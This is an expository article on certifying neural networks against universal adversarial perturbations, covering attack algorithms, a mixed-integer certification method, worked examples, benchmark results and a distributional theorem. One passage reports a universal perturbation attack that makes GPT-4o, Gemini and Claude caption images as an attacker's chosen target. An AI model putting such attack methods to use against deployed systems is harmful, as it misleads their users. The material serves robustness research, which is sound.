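# Certifying neural networks against universal adversarial perturbations

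## One perturbation for many inputs, and what it means to certify against it

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one small change that makes a classifier get many of the inputs it is added to wrong. For an image classifier, it is a faint pattern of pixel values added identically to every picture. Certifying a classifier against UAPs means proving that, on a given set of inputs, no perturbation below a certain size can push its accuracy under a certain number. Researchers have known of the attack since 2016. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certification method built for it.

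A neural network classifier passes an input vector x, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers and outputs one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's, so the network classifies x correctly exactly when all its margins are positive.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The alteration is a vector δ added to the input x, and "slightly" usually means that no entry of δ exceeds some number ε in absolute value. All the δ within that limit form the ε-ball of the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a vector by the largest absolute value of its entries. On images with pixel values from 0 to 255, ε = 10 lets each value change by at most 10. Most adversarial attacks compute a new δ for each input, but a universal attack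 uses the same δ for all of them.

### How attackers find a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the first algorithm for finding a universal perturbation δ. It starts from δ = 0 and goes through a set of sample images one at a time, skipping any image whose label the current δ already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra push that carries the perturbed image over the decision boundary (the surface where the network's label changes), adds that push to δ, and projects the sum back into the ball of allowed perturbations. It repeats this over several passes, until δ changes the label on a large enough share of the sample. The algorithm accepts any δ in the ball that reaches this share, rather than searching for the worst one, and shuffling the images gives a different δ each time.

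The usual measure is the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on 50,000 other images. With ε = 10, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the unseen images. The perturbations also worked across networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the other five.

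It isn't obvious that such vectors should exist. On one network, random vectors changed about 10% of the labels, while a universal perturbation of equal Euclidean length changed 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the difference to the decision boundary. They computed the shortest way across it for each of many images and found that these directions lie mostly in a subspace of far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector drawn from the 100 leading dimensions of that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. The follow-up *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves that small universal perturbations must exist if the boundary curves in the same way along directions that many inputs share, and reports that the boundaries of deep networks do curve like this.

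Later attacks train δ to maximise the network's average loss (a number that grows as its predictions get worse) over a batch of perturbed images, while keeping δ in the ε-ball. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, deliberately made this training harder. Before each update of δ, their method adjusts both the network's weights and the images to lower the loss, then looks for a δ that raises it. With a perturbation of the same size as in 2016, the average fooling rate on five ImageNet networks was 95.92%, against 82.46% for the original algorithm. The gain is much larger when images are scarce. With 500 sample images, the new method reached 96.55% on VGG-19 and the old one 26.09%. The five networks all date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures show progress in attacks more than how vulnerable current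 classifiers are. Other attacks use no sample images, as in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025).

### Why anyone would settle for a single perturbation

Using the same δ for every input restricts the attacker. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, note that a UAP is less effective than input-specific perturbations of the same norm. They study UAPs anyway because input-specific attacks are often impossible in practice. To tailor a perturbation to each input, an attacker must know the input in advance, compute the perturbation in real time and combine the two exactly. Someone who puts a sticker on a camera lens, or plays a disturbing sound near a microphone, can do none of this. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, add that a precomputed perturbation needs no computing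 power at the point of attack, and *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) gives much the same reason for considering UAPs.

Weather also changes the sticker's contrast, and a slight turn shifts its pixels. Xu and Singh found that ordinary UAPs lose much of their effect under such changes. They trained UAPs that withstand the changes better, by up to 23%, but showed this only in simulation because they had no printer that could make the stickers.

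An attack on commercial models shows most clearly how much reuse matters. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make image-captioning models describe any picture as though it were a target picture chosen by the attacker. They had no access to the models' internals, so they trained each perturbation on public image encoders, using 20 images per target, and then tested it on 30 others. An attempt succeeded if the model's caption was close enough to its caption for the target. Against GPT-4o, the best per-image method succeeded 93.0% of the time on the images it had trained on, but only 3.3% of the time when its perturbations were applied to new images. Perturbations trained to be universal succeeded on 61.7% of new images against GPT-4o, 56.7% against Gemini-2.0 and only 15.9% against Claude.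 GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0 are several generations old, and the perturbations were fairly large (up to 16 on the 0–255 scale). *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) had already produced UAPs that transfer across datasets, models and tasks for CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images with text.

Banerjee, Xu and Singh go further in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), saying that robustness against input-specific attacks gives too pessimistic a picture of practical robustness. That seems right for the camera lens but wrong for someone who uploads a fake photograph to a website, because they have the file and as much time as they like. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) covers this second case, using attacks that can alter only a band at the top or bottom of an AI-made image. One shared perturbation made a detector classify about 35% of the fakes as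 real, and perturbations made for each image fooled it more often. Which threat to certify against therefore depends on the attacker, and a proof against per-input attacks also covers universal ones.

Defences have mostly been tested by experiment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on perturbed images and then ran a new attack on it. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but it was 80.0% after a second round of retraining. Akhtar and colleagues put a separate network in front of the classifier to clean its inputs, and report a success rate of up to 97.5% against unseen perturbations. These figures hold only for the attacks tested. Zeng and colleagues point out that no attack can try every δ in the ball, so a defence that survives current attacks may fail against later ones. A certificate must cover every δ in the ball.

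### Worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation

Take k inputs x₁, …, x_k with known correct classes. For a perturbation δ, let cᵢ(δ) be 1 if the network classifies xᵢ + δ correctly, meaning that all its margins there are positive, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case UAP accuracy is the lowest average that any single δ can cause:

worst-case UAP accuracy = min over δ in the ε-ball of (1/k) · [c₁(δ) + … + c_k(δ)]

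Zeng et al. and Banerjee et al. both use this definition. Finding or bounding this number for k given inputs is the k-UAP problem. The number differs slightly from the fooling rate used in the attack papers, which counts changed labels whether or not the original label was right. A fooling rate of 96% therefore does not translate exactly into an accuracy of 4%.

We can also ask whether any single δ flips all k inputs. Such a δ is a common perturbation for the set, and one exists exactly when the worst-case UAP accuracy is zero. Banerjee and colleagues call questions of this type relational because they concern several executions of the network, each on one input, and the relation between them. Here the relation is that the difference between two perturbed inputs equals the difference between the two originals, whatever δ the attacker picks.

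Most earlier work on certification asks about per-input robustness, the share of inputs that no perturbation in the ε-ball can flip when each input may have its own:

per-input robustness = (1/k) · [min over δ of c₁(δ) + … + min over δ of c_k(δ)]

The two formulas have the same ingredients in a different order, with the minimum moved inside the average. This can only lower the result. For any one δ, each cᵢ(δ) is at least as large as its own minimum, so the average at that δ is at least the average of the minima, and this remains true at the worst δ. Hence

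per-input robustness ≤ worst-case UAP accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular δ

The left half means that a per-input certificate is also valid against UAPs, though it may be far too low. An attack provides the right half, because the worst case is at least as bad as the effect of any δ the attacker finds.

A small example has all of this in it. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let three inputs, each with only one rival class, have the margins

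- 0.5 + δ for the first,
- 0.5 − δ for the second,
- 0.2 + 0.5δ for the third.

An attacker who can treat each input separately picks δ = −1 for the first, δ = 1 for the second and δ = −1 for the third. The margins drop to −0.5, −0.5 and −0.3. All three inputs flip, and per-input robustness is 0 of 3. With a shared δ the attacker has to choose:

| δ | Inputs that flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| from −1 to −0.5 | first and third | 1/3 |
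| above −0.5, up to −0.4 | third | 2/3 |
| between −0.4 and 0.5 | none | 3/3 |
| from 0.5 to 1 | second | 2/3 |

The first input flips only when δ is at most −0.5, and the second only when δ is at least 0.5, so no single δ flips both. The worst-case UAP accuracy is 1/3. A per-input certifier could not certify any of the three inputs, even though every δ leaves at least one of them correctly classified (not always the same one). An attacker who tried only δ = 1 would report an accuracy of 2/3, which overestimates the worst-case accuracy.

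The gap comes entirely from inputs that need perturbations in opposite directions to flip. A single perturbation can flip both the first and third inputs, so treating those two separately loses nothing. The gap also depends on the size of the ball. If δ may only range from −0.45 to 0.45, only the third input can flip, and both measures equal 2/3. A method that accounts for the shared perturbation can improve on per-input certificates only when the ball is large enough to flip several inputs separately, but no single δ in it flips them all.

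### Linear bounds on the margin

The margins in the example were straight lines and could be checked with a table, but those of a real network bend. Its layers alternate between affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) and a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If every ReLU were fixed as on or off, the whole network would be one affine function. But the states depend on δ, and N undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification is NP-hard even for one input and a small ReLU network, and Zeng and colleagues start from this result. Nobody knows an exact method whose running time stays manageable on every network as networks grow.

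Verifiers therefore usually compute a lower bound on the margin, which is easier than computing the margin exactly. Suppose the input z to a ReLU stays between l and u over the whole ε-ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0, so neither case needs approximation. If l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU bends at zero, and the verifier bounds it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the end points (l, 0) and (u, u), so its formula is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1.

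The verifier then works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Wherever a ReLU's output has a positive coefficient, the verifier puts the lower line in its place, and wherever the coefficient is negative, the upper line. Either way the result can only go down. Next it substitutes the affine map that produced z, arrives at the layer before, and carries on until only the perturbation is left:

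margin(δ) ≥ a·δ + b for every δ in the ε-ball

A function of this form is called a linear bound. Here a is a vector with as many entries as the input, and b is a number. Each pair of an input and a rival class has its own a and b.

An example with one neuron shows how this loses precision. Let δ again run from −1 to 1, let z = 2δ + 1, and let the margin be 2 − ReLU(z). Then z runs from −1 to 3, and the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. Because the ReLU enters with a negative sign, we replace it with the upper line, which gives the linear bound 0.5 − 1.5δ. This bound equals the true margin at both ends of the range and is lower in between. The true margin is positive for every δ below 1/2, but the bound is positive only for δ below 1/3, so for δ between 1/3 and 1/2 the network is right but the bound cannot confirm it. In a deep network, such losses accumulate from layer to layer.

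A per-input certifier now needs the smallest value that a·δ + b takes anywhere in the ball. Each entry of δ contributes its own term to the sum, and the attacker can set each entry separately. The worst choice for an entry is −ε where the matching entry of a is positive, and +ε where it is negative. Every entry of a thus takes away ε times its absolute value, and the minimum is

b − ε‖a‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. With a = (2, −1), b = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, for instance, the minimum is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the certifier cannot vouch for that input. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, no perturbation in the ball can flip the input.

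A per-input method loses the requirement that all inputs share one δ at this last step. The δ that attains the minimum depends on the signs in a, which differ from one input to the next. In the three-input example, the coefficients are 1, −1 and 0.5, the minima fall at δ = −1, 1 and −1, and the formula returns −0.5, −0.5 and −0.3 as before. Once the verifier has replaced each line with its lowest value, the information that the first two inputs need opposite perturbations is gone. Zeng and colleagues instead keep each line as a function of the shared δ and look for the δ that brings the most lines to zero or below.

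### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies anything false. It is complete if it can also prove every true property of the kind it handles. Linear bounds give a sound verifier, since they are never above the true margin, but not a complete one, as the perturbations between 1/3 and 1/2 showed. If an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, there may still be no attack on that input. Similarly, a certified UAP accuracy (a proven lower bound on the worst case) of 40% does not mean that some δ brings the accuracy down to 40%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

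Nearly all the methods use two general tools. The first is the mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These usually encode yes-or-no facts, such as whether an input is still classified correctly or whether a ReLU is on. With one such variable for every undecided ReLU, a MILP can describe the network exactly, and a solver with enough time would find the true worst case. Zeng and colleagues rule this out as too computationally demanding, because the number of whole-number variables grows with the number of neurons, and even very small networks have thousands. They instead compute the linear bounds first and use the MILP only to determine which inputs a shared δ can cause the network to misclassify, so the number of these variables depends on the number of inputs and classes. This makes the method incomplete,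 because the MILP can be no more accurate than the bounds it receives.

Branch and bound, the other tool, recovers some of that accuracy. It splits a problem into cases and bounds each case separately. For a ReLU network, the natural split is on whether one neuron's ReLU is on or off. Within each case that neuron is exactly linear, so its two enclosing lines merge into one. In the one-neuron example, a single split recovers all of the lost accuracy. The margin is 2 with the ReLU off and 1 − 2δ with it on, so the network is right for every δ below 1/2.

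In a larger network, the verifier stops splitting any case whose bound already proves the property and splits the others again. The method is complete if it can continue until every ReLU has a fixed state, but the number of cases can double with each round of splits, and on large networks the verifier runs out of time long before that. If it stops early, the lowest bound among its cases is still sound.

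## The first certificate, from linear bounds and a mixed-integer program

Zeng and colleagues (ICLR 2023) first compute a linear bound on every margin of every input, with the same unknown δ in all the bounds. They then find the δ in the ε-ball for which the fewest inputs have only positive bounds. The share of inputs with only positive bounds at that δ is the certified UAP accuracy. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) calls this the "I/O formulation". "Input-layer formulation" is more descriptive, because only the perturbation added at the input connects the executions.

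### Linear bounds with one shared unknown

The bounds come from auto_LiRPA, a tool that Kaidi Xu and colleagues released in 2020. In per-input verification the variable is usually the perturbed input xᵢ + δ, so for input i and rival class j the tool returns a bound of the form

margin ≥ ãᵢⱼ·(xᵢ + δ) + b̃ᵢⱼ

Zeng and colleagues instead tell the tool that xᵢ is a constant and δ the variable, and get

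margin ≥ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ

Since xᵢ is a known vector, multiplying out the first form also gives a bound of the second form, with aᵢⱼ = ãᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ = ãᵢⱼ·xᵢ + b̃ᵢⱼ. The change doesn't tighten any bound by itself, but it makes every bound in the batch a function of the same vector. The second step works with these functions rather than with their minima.

A batch of 100 images from MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes, 28 × 28 greyscale pixels each) gives 900 such functions, one for each pair of an image and one of its nine rival classes. Each function has 784 coefficients, one per pixel.

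### Finding the worst shared perturbation

Write Lᵢⱼ(δ) for the bound aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ. At a given δ, the bounds certify input i if Lᵢⱼ(δ) is positive for every rival class j. The second step looks for the δ at which they certify the fewest inputs:

certified UAP accuracy = min over δ in the ε-ball of (1/k) · [number of inputs i with Lᵢⱼ(δ) > 0 for every j]

This number is a valid certificate because a positive bound implies a positive margin. At every δ, the count is at most the number of inputs the network classifies correctly, so its minimum is at most the true worst case. The certificate is also at least as high as the per-input result from the same bounds, because an input whose minima bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁ are all positive counts as certified at every δ, including the worst one.

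The difficulty is that the count moves in jumps. As δ varies, an input contributes 1 until one of its bounds reaches zero, and then contributes 0. A linear program cannot express such a jump, but whole-number variables can. Theorem 1 of Zeng and colleagues turns the search into the following mixed-integer program:

minimise (1/k) · [q₁ + … + q_k]

subject to these constraints for every input i and all its rival classes j and j′:

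1. −τ(1 − qᵢ) ≤ Σⱼ sᵢⱼLᵢⱼ(δ) ≤ τqᵢ
2. Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1
3. sᵢⱼLᵢⱼ(δ) − τ(1 − sᵢⱼ) ≤ Lᵢⱼ′(δ)
4. every qᵢ and every sᵢⱼ is 0 or 1
5. every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε

The variable qᵢ indicates whether the bounds certify input i at the chosen δ. The variables sᵢⱼ identify the hardest rival class, the one with the lowest bound. Constraint 2 requires exactly one sᵢⱼ to be 1 for each input i, so the sum in constraint 1 equals the bound for that class.

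The constant τ switches constraints on and off. It must be at least the sum of |Lᵢⱼ(δ)| over the rival classes, for every input and every δ in the ball. Summing ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁ + |bᵢⱼ| over the rivals of each input and taking the largest total gives a large enough value. In constraint 3, setting sᵢⱼ = 1 leaves Lᵢⱼ(δ) ≤ Lᵢⱼ′(δ), so class j must have the lowest bound. Setting sᵢⱼ = 0 leaves −τ ≤ Lᵢⱼ′(δ), which is always true. Similarly, constraint 1 requires the lowest bound to be zero or more when qᵢ = 1, and zero or less when qᵢ = 0. If the bound is exactly zero, both values are possible and minimising gives qᵢ = 0, which is the cautious choice because a bound of zero doesn't prove that the margin is positive.

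The program has the same minimum as the count. If δ minimises the count, setting each qᵢ and sᵢⱼ to match it satisfies all the constraints, so the program's minimum is no higher than the smallest count. Conversely, in any optimal solution of the program, the constraints and the minimisation together force each qᵢ to its correct value, so the minimum is no lower either. Constraint 3 makes the meaning of s explicit, but the minimum would be the same without it, because minimising already selects a rival with a bound of zero or less whenever there is one.

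As Zeng and colleagues print it, the program is not quite linear, because sᵢⱼ multiplies a function of δ and both are unknown. There is a standard repair. Put a new variable wᵢⱼ in place of the product and require

−τsᵢⱼ ≤ wᵢⱼ ≤ τsᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ(δ) − τ(1 − sᵢⱼ) ≤ wᵢⱼ ≤ Lᵢⱼ(δ) + τ(1 − sᵢⱼ)

The first pair of inequalities makes wᵢⱼ zero when sᵢⱼ = 0, and the second pair makes it equal to Lᵢⱼ(δ) when sᵢⱼ = 1. The repair adds no integer variables.

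### Why the program stays small

With k inputs and K classes, there are k variables q and k(K − 1) variables s, for a total of kK, or 1,000 for 100 MNIST images. None of them corresponds to a neuron, because auto_LiRPA has already reduced the network to linear functions of δ. If a network had 3,000 undecided ReLUs per image, an exact encoding of the same 100 images would need 300,000 variables. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, which is why Banerjee and Singh consider exact encodings infeasible in practice even for small networks.

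Computing the bounds still takes longer on a larger network, and the bounds are usually looser. Zeng and colleagues say that the method cannot yet handle ImageNet models.

Larger batches also take longer to solve. Banerjee and Singh timed the input-layer formulation on a small MNIST network. It took 2.65 seconds on average for 20 images and 31.76 seconds for 50. On a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the time rose from 3.46 seconds for 10 images to 91.74 for 25. They attribute the slow runs to images that stay in the program even though the per-input verifier has already certified them. These images could be removed without loss, since their q is 1 at every δ. Zeng and colleagues give no solving times, but they ran the method on 1,000 MNIST images at once for a theorem that extends the certificate to the whole data distribution.

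A solver that runs out of time can still provide a certificate, because it keeps a proven lower bound on the minimum. It also keeps the best δ found so far, but the value at that δ is not a valid certificate because another δ may give a lower value.

### The program on the three-input example

The three inputs had the margins 0.5 + δ, 0.5 − δ and 0.2 + 0.5δ, with δ between −1 and 1. These are straight lines already, so each margin is its own linear bound. Each input has only one rival class, so every s is 1. None of the three bounds exceeds 1.5 in absolute value, which makes τ = 1.5 large enough. The program is then

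minimise (1/3) · [q₁ + q₂ + q₃]

subject to

- −1.5(1 − q₁) ≤ 0.5 + δ ≤ 1.5q₁
- −1.5(1 − q₂) ≤ 0.5 − δ ≤ 1.5q₂
- −1.5(1 − q₃) ≤ 0.2 + 0.5δ ≤ 1.5q₃

with each q equal to 0 or 1. Could all three be 0? Then the first line would require δ ≤ −0.5 and the second δ ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. The next best value is a single 1, and there are three places to put it. With q₃ = 1, the first two lines contradict each other as before. With q₁ = 1, the second line needs δ ≥ 0.5 and the third needs δ ≤ −0.4. With q₂ = 1, the first line needs δ ≤ −0.5 and the third δ ≤ −0.4, and any δ from −1 to −0.5 satisfies both. The minimum is therefore 1/3, which matches the true worst-case UAP accuracy.

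Adding a second rival class for the third input, with the margin 0.3 − 0.5δ, shows how s works. At δ = −0.7 the two bounds are −0.15 and 0.65. Selecting the second rival would violate constraint 3, which would require 0.65 ≤ −0.15, so s selects the first and q₃ is 0. At δ = 0.8 the bounds are 0.6 and −0.1, so s selects the second rival and q₃ is again 0. For δ strictly between −0.4 and 0.6, both bounds are positive and q₃ is 1. The perturbations that may flip this input therefore form two separate intervals, which an ordinary linear program can't describe because its feasible set never has a gap. The minimum is still 1/3, but the attacker can now reach it at either end of the range.

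### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zeng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary per-input certification, using auto_LiRPA for both. They tested five networks on 100 random images per dataset and averaged each result over three runs with different random seeds. Of the three MNIST networks, Conv-small and Conv-4-layer have four layers each and Conv-big has seven. Conv-4-layer has a larger hidden layer than Conv-small. Some networks were trained normally ("natural" training), and others were trained adversarially on images attacked with perturbations of up to 32/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

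The table shows the share of MNIST images certified, in per cent, first by the per-input method and then by the input-layer formulation.

| Training | ε | Conv-small | Conv-4-layer | Conv-big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4/255 | 94.00 → 95.00 | 93.33 → 95.33 | 41.67 → 45.33 |
| Natural | 6/255 | 80.67 → 86.33 | 69.00 → 78.67 | 6.67 → 8.67 |
| Natural | 8/255 | 52.33 → 63.33 | 40.67 → 52.0 | 0 → 0 |
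| Adversarial | 16/255 | 94.67 → 95.33 | 96.67 → 97.00 | 69.67 → 70.67 |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 34.67 → 44.33 | 54.33 → 67.0 | 0 → 0 |

On CIFAR-10 they tested only adversarially trained networks, because naturally trained ones were highly vulnerable even at ε = 1/255. At ε = 1/255, the certified share rose from 43.33% to 46.33% on ResNet-2B and from 51.00% to 54.67% on ResNet-4B. At ε = 3/255, it rose from 28.67% to 33.00% on ResNet-2B, but both methods certified 0% on ResNet-4B.

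For Conv-4-layer at 8/255, the per-input bounds don't rule out an attacker flipping the predictions on about 59 of the 100 images by perturbing each one separately. The program proves that no single perturbation flips more than about 48. The network is the same, so the 11-point difference comes entirely from a better proof. The standard deviation over the three runs was more than 6 points for each method, so the exact levels are uncertain, but with the same images and bounds, the program can never certify less than the per-input method.

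The gain is largest at intermediate sizes of the ball. At the smallest ε, the per-input method already certifies most images on the two smaller networks, which leaves little room for improvement. The largest gain, 12.67 points, is on the adversarially trained Conv-4-layer at 32/255, where the per-input method certifies about half the images. At the same ε, both methods certify nothing on Conv-big. A result of 0% means only that at some δ in the ball, each of the 100 images has at least one bound at or below zero. Conv-big gains little even at 4/255, where more than half the images are still uncertified. Zeng and colleagues suggest that looser bounds may explain its poor results.

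Banerjee and Singh found smaller gains when they ran the method as a baseline for their own. They tested 14 networks, each on ten random batches of 20 images for MNIST or 10 for CIFAR-10. The input-layer formulation improved on the per-input verifier by just under 3 points on average and 9.5 at most, and it made no difference on three networks.

The small batches may be part of the explanation. Banerjee and Singh repeated some of the tests with more images, and on the naturally trained MNIST network the advantage grew from 9.5 points with 20 images to 14.2 with 50. A larger batch is more likely to contain images that need opposite changes, which would explain the growth.

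### What the bounds lose inside the network

The program solves its own part exactly, so any loss of accuracy comes from the linear bounds. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how much they can cost. Let the input be a single number x, and let the margin be 1.4 − ReLU(2x − 9) − ReLU(−2x − 9). Take the inputs x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −5, and let δ again run from −1 to 1. Only the first neuron can switch on for x₁, and only the second for x₂, so the two margins are

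- 1.4 − ReLU(1 + 2δ) for x₁, which flips when δ is at least 0.2,
- 1.4 − ReLU(1 − 2δ) for x₂, which flips when δ is at most −0.2.

No single δ flips both, and the worst-case UAP accuracy is 1/2. But the verifier must replace each ReLU with its upper line. The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3 in both cases, as in the earlier one-neuron example, so the bounds are −0.1 − 1.5δ and −0.1 + 1.5δ. Both are −0.1 at δ = 0, so the program reports a certified accuracy of 0 with δ = 0 as the worst perturbation, even though the network classifies both inputs correctly there. A better solver would return the same answer because the error comes from the linear bounds.

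Tighter bounds would help, and the program accepts linear bounds from any source. Banerjee and Singh tested the effect of tighter bounds by tuning the slope α of each ReLU's lower line separately for every input, without a shared δ. On four networks trained with interval bound propagation, which optimises certified bounds directly, this per-input method beat the input-layer formulation with untuned bounds by 9 to 13 points. On one of the two CIFAR-10 networks, it certified 63%, against 50%. On the two naturally trained networks, the input-layer formulation did better (48% against 42.5% on MNIST). Using the tuned bounds in the program raised the MNIST figure from 48% to 50.5%, but on the four networks with certified training it added at most half a point over tuning alone.

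Tuning each input's bounds separately still ignores any relation between the hidden layers of different executions. Suppose that, at some δ, a neuron receives the value z = 1 for two different images. Its output is then 1 in both executions. If z can range from −1 to 3, the upper line gives 1.5 and the lower line with slope 0 gives 0. Now suppose that a higher output from this neuron helps the first image and hurts the second, which can happen when their correct classes differ. The verifier uses 0 in the first image's bound and 1.5 in the second's. Each choice is valid by itself, but the two outputs can't occur together, because the neuron gives equal outputs for equal inputs. A constraint on the difference between the outputs would rule this pair out, but the program can't include one because it contains only δ and the finished bounds.

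Banerjee and Singh (2024) give this as the reason the method improves only modestly on per-input verification, as do Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*. Later verifiers relate the executions before the bounds are final, to recover the loss. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use this idea in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. They bound the difference between two executions at each neuron and split cases on the sign of that difference. They apply the method to global robustness, the requirement that any two similar inputs in a region give similar outputs, rather than to UAPs.

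## From a batch of inputs to the whole data distribution

A certified UAP accuracy of 52% on 100 images applies only to those images, but a sticker on a camera lens will affect others too. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a statistical theorem that turns the certificate for a random batch into a bound for the distribution the batch came from.

### The theorem and its proof

Let U(δ) be the population accuracy under δ, meaning the probability that the network classifies a newly drawn input correctly once δ has been added to it. Draw n inputs independently from the distribution, compute a certified UAP accuracy for them, and choose a failure probability ξ, such as 0.1. Theorem 2 of Zeng and colleagues then says that, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the batch,

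U(δ) ≥ batch certificate − t* for every δ in the ε-ball

where the slack t* is the positive solution of

(1 + 4t*) ln(1 + 4t*) − 4t* = (4/n) ln(1/ξ)

The slack depends only on n and ξ. The size of the network, the number of pixels and the radius ε affect the certificate but not t*.

The three-input example shows why some slack is necessary. Suppose the three inputs make up the whole population, in equal shares. The worst-case population accuracy is then 1/3, for instance at δ = −0.7. A batch containing only the first two inputs has a worst-case accuracy of 1/2, because no single δ flips both, and this is too high to serve as a guarantee for the population. A batch of the first and third inputs has a worst-case accuracy of 0, which is too low but still a valid lower bound.

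For the proof, let δ* be the perturbation under which the network has the lowest population accuracy. It depends on the network and the distribution but not on the batch. Its value is unknown, but the proof doesn't require it.

1. By the choice of δ*, U(δ) ≥ U(δ*) for every δ in the ball.
2. The batch certificate is at most the network's accuracy on the batch at δ*, because the certificate holds for every δ in the ball and δ* is one of them.
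3. The batch accuracy at δ* is an average of n independent yes-or-no results, each of which is a yes with probability U(δ*). Like the share of heads in n coin tosses, it rarely ends up far above that probability. The chance that it exceeds U(δ*) by more than t* is at most ξ.

Unless this rare event happens, the certificate is at most U(δ*) + t*, and so at most U(δ) + t* for every δ.

The equation for t* comes from Bennett's inequality (1962). If n independent bounded variables each have variance σ², the probability that their average exceeds its mean by more than t is at most exp(−nσ²h(t/σ²)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u. A yes-or-no variable has a variance of at most 1/4, and the bound is weakest there. Substituting σ² = 1/4 and setting the bound equal to ξ gives the equation.

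Zeng and colleagues' proof differs slightly from the three-step version above. At δ*, they count an input only if the linear bounds certify it. This gives a stronger inequality with an extra term, the population accuracy at δ* minus the share of the population that the bounds certify there. Tighter linear bounds make this term smaller and bring the batch certificate closer to the truth. Computing the term would require knowing δ*, so they drop it, which is safe because it is never negative. The three-step version works for any sound batch certificate, including the lower bound that a solver returns when it runs out of time and certificates from verifiers that choose the bounds of several inputs together.

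### Why the proof needs only one perturbation

Step 3 applies the inequality to only one δ, although the theorem covers every δ in the ball. This may look like a mistake, because the program searches the whole ball for the worst δ on the batch, and searching over many candidates usually invalidates a statistical guarantee. For example, a model chosen for its high accuracy on some data tends to do worse on new data, because part of its accuracy was due to luck.

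The program searches for the lowest accuracy on the batch, so chance variation that affects the search makes the certificate too low, which is safe. The certificate can be too high only if the batch is unusually easy at every δ, including δ*, so it is enough to bound the probability that the batch is unusually easy at δ*.

The usual alternative is to show that batch accuracy is close to population accuracy at all perturbations at once. This means covering the ball with a finite grid and adding up the failure probabilities of the grid points (a union bound). For MNIST, even a grid with two values per pixel has 2^784 points, and with 1,000 images the bound on the gap between batch and population accuracy would be about 0.52. Guarantees for trained models often have to allow for a similar gap. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) measures the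 model's complexity by covering numbers, which count the points such a grid needs, and notes that these numbers can become prohibitively large for deep networks.

An argument about one fixed δ wouldn't support a claim in the opposite direction. If an attacker finds a perturbation that lowers accuracy on a batch to 30%, Theorem 2 doesn't imply that it lowers population accuracy to anywhere near 30%, because the attacker fitted it to that batch.

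### The size of the slack

The table gives t* at ξ = 0.1 (90% confidence). The last column shows the slack from Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that can replace Bennett's in step 3.

| Inputs n | t* | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.616 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.339 |
| 20 | 0.276 | 0.240 |
| 50 | 0.166 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 200 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

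With one or two inputs, t* is above 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. With 20 inputs, even a perfect batch certificate guarantees only about 72% on the population. For large n, the slack shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the theorem on the naturally trained Conv-4-layer network for MNIST at ε = 6/255. From 1,000 images they conclude, with at least 90% confidence, that the population accuracy exceeds 84.73% under any perturbation in the ball. Adding back the 3.47 points of slack gives a batch certificate of about 88.2%.

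Hoeffding's slack, √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)), is smaller than t* at every n. Replacing h(u) with u²/2 in the equation for t* gives exactly Hoeffding's formula, and because h(u) is less than u²/2 for every positive u, t* must be larger. Bennett's inequality is better when the variance is known to be small, but replacing an unknown variance with 1/4 removes that advantage.

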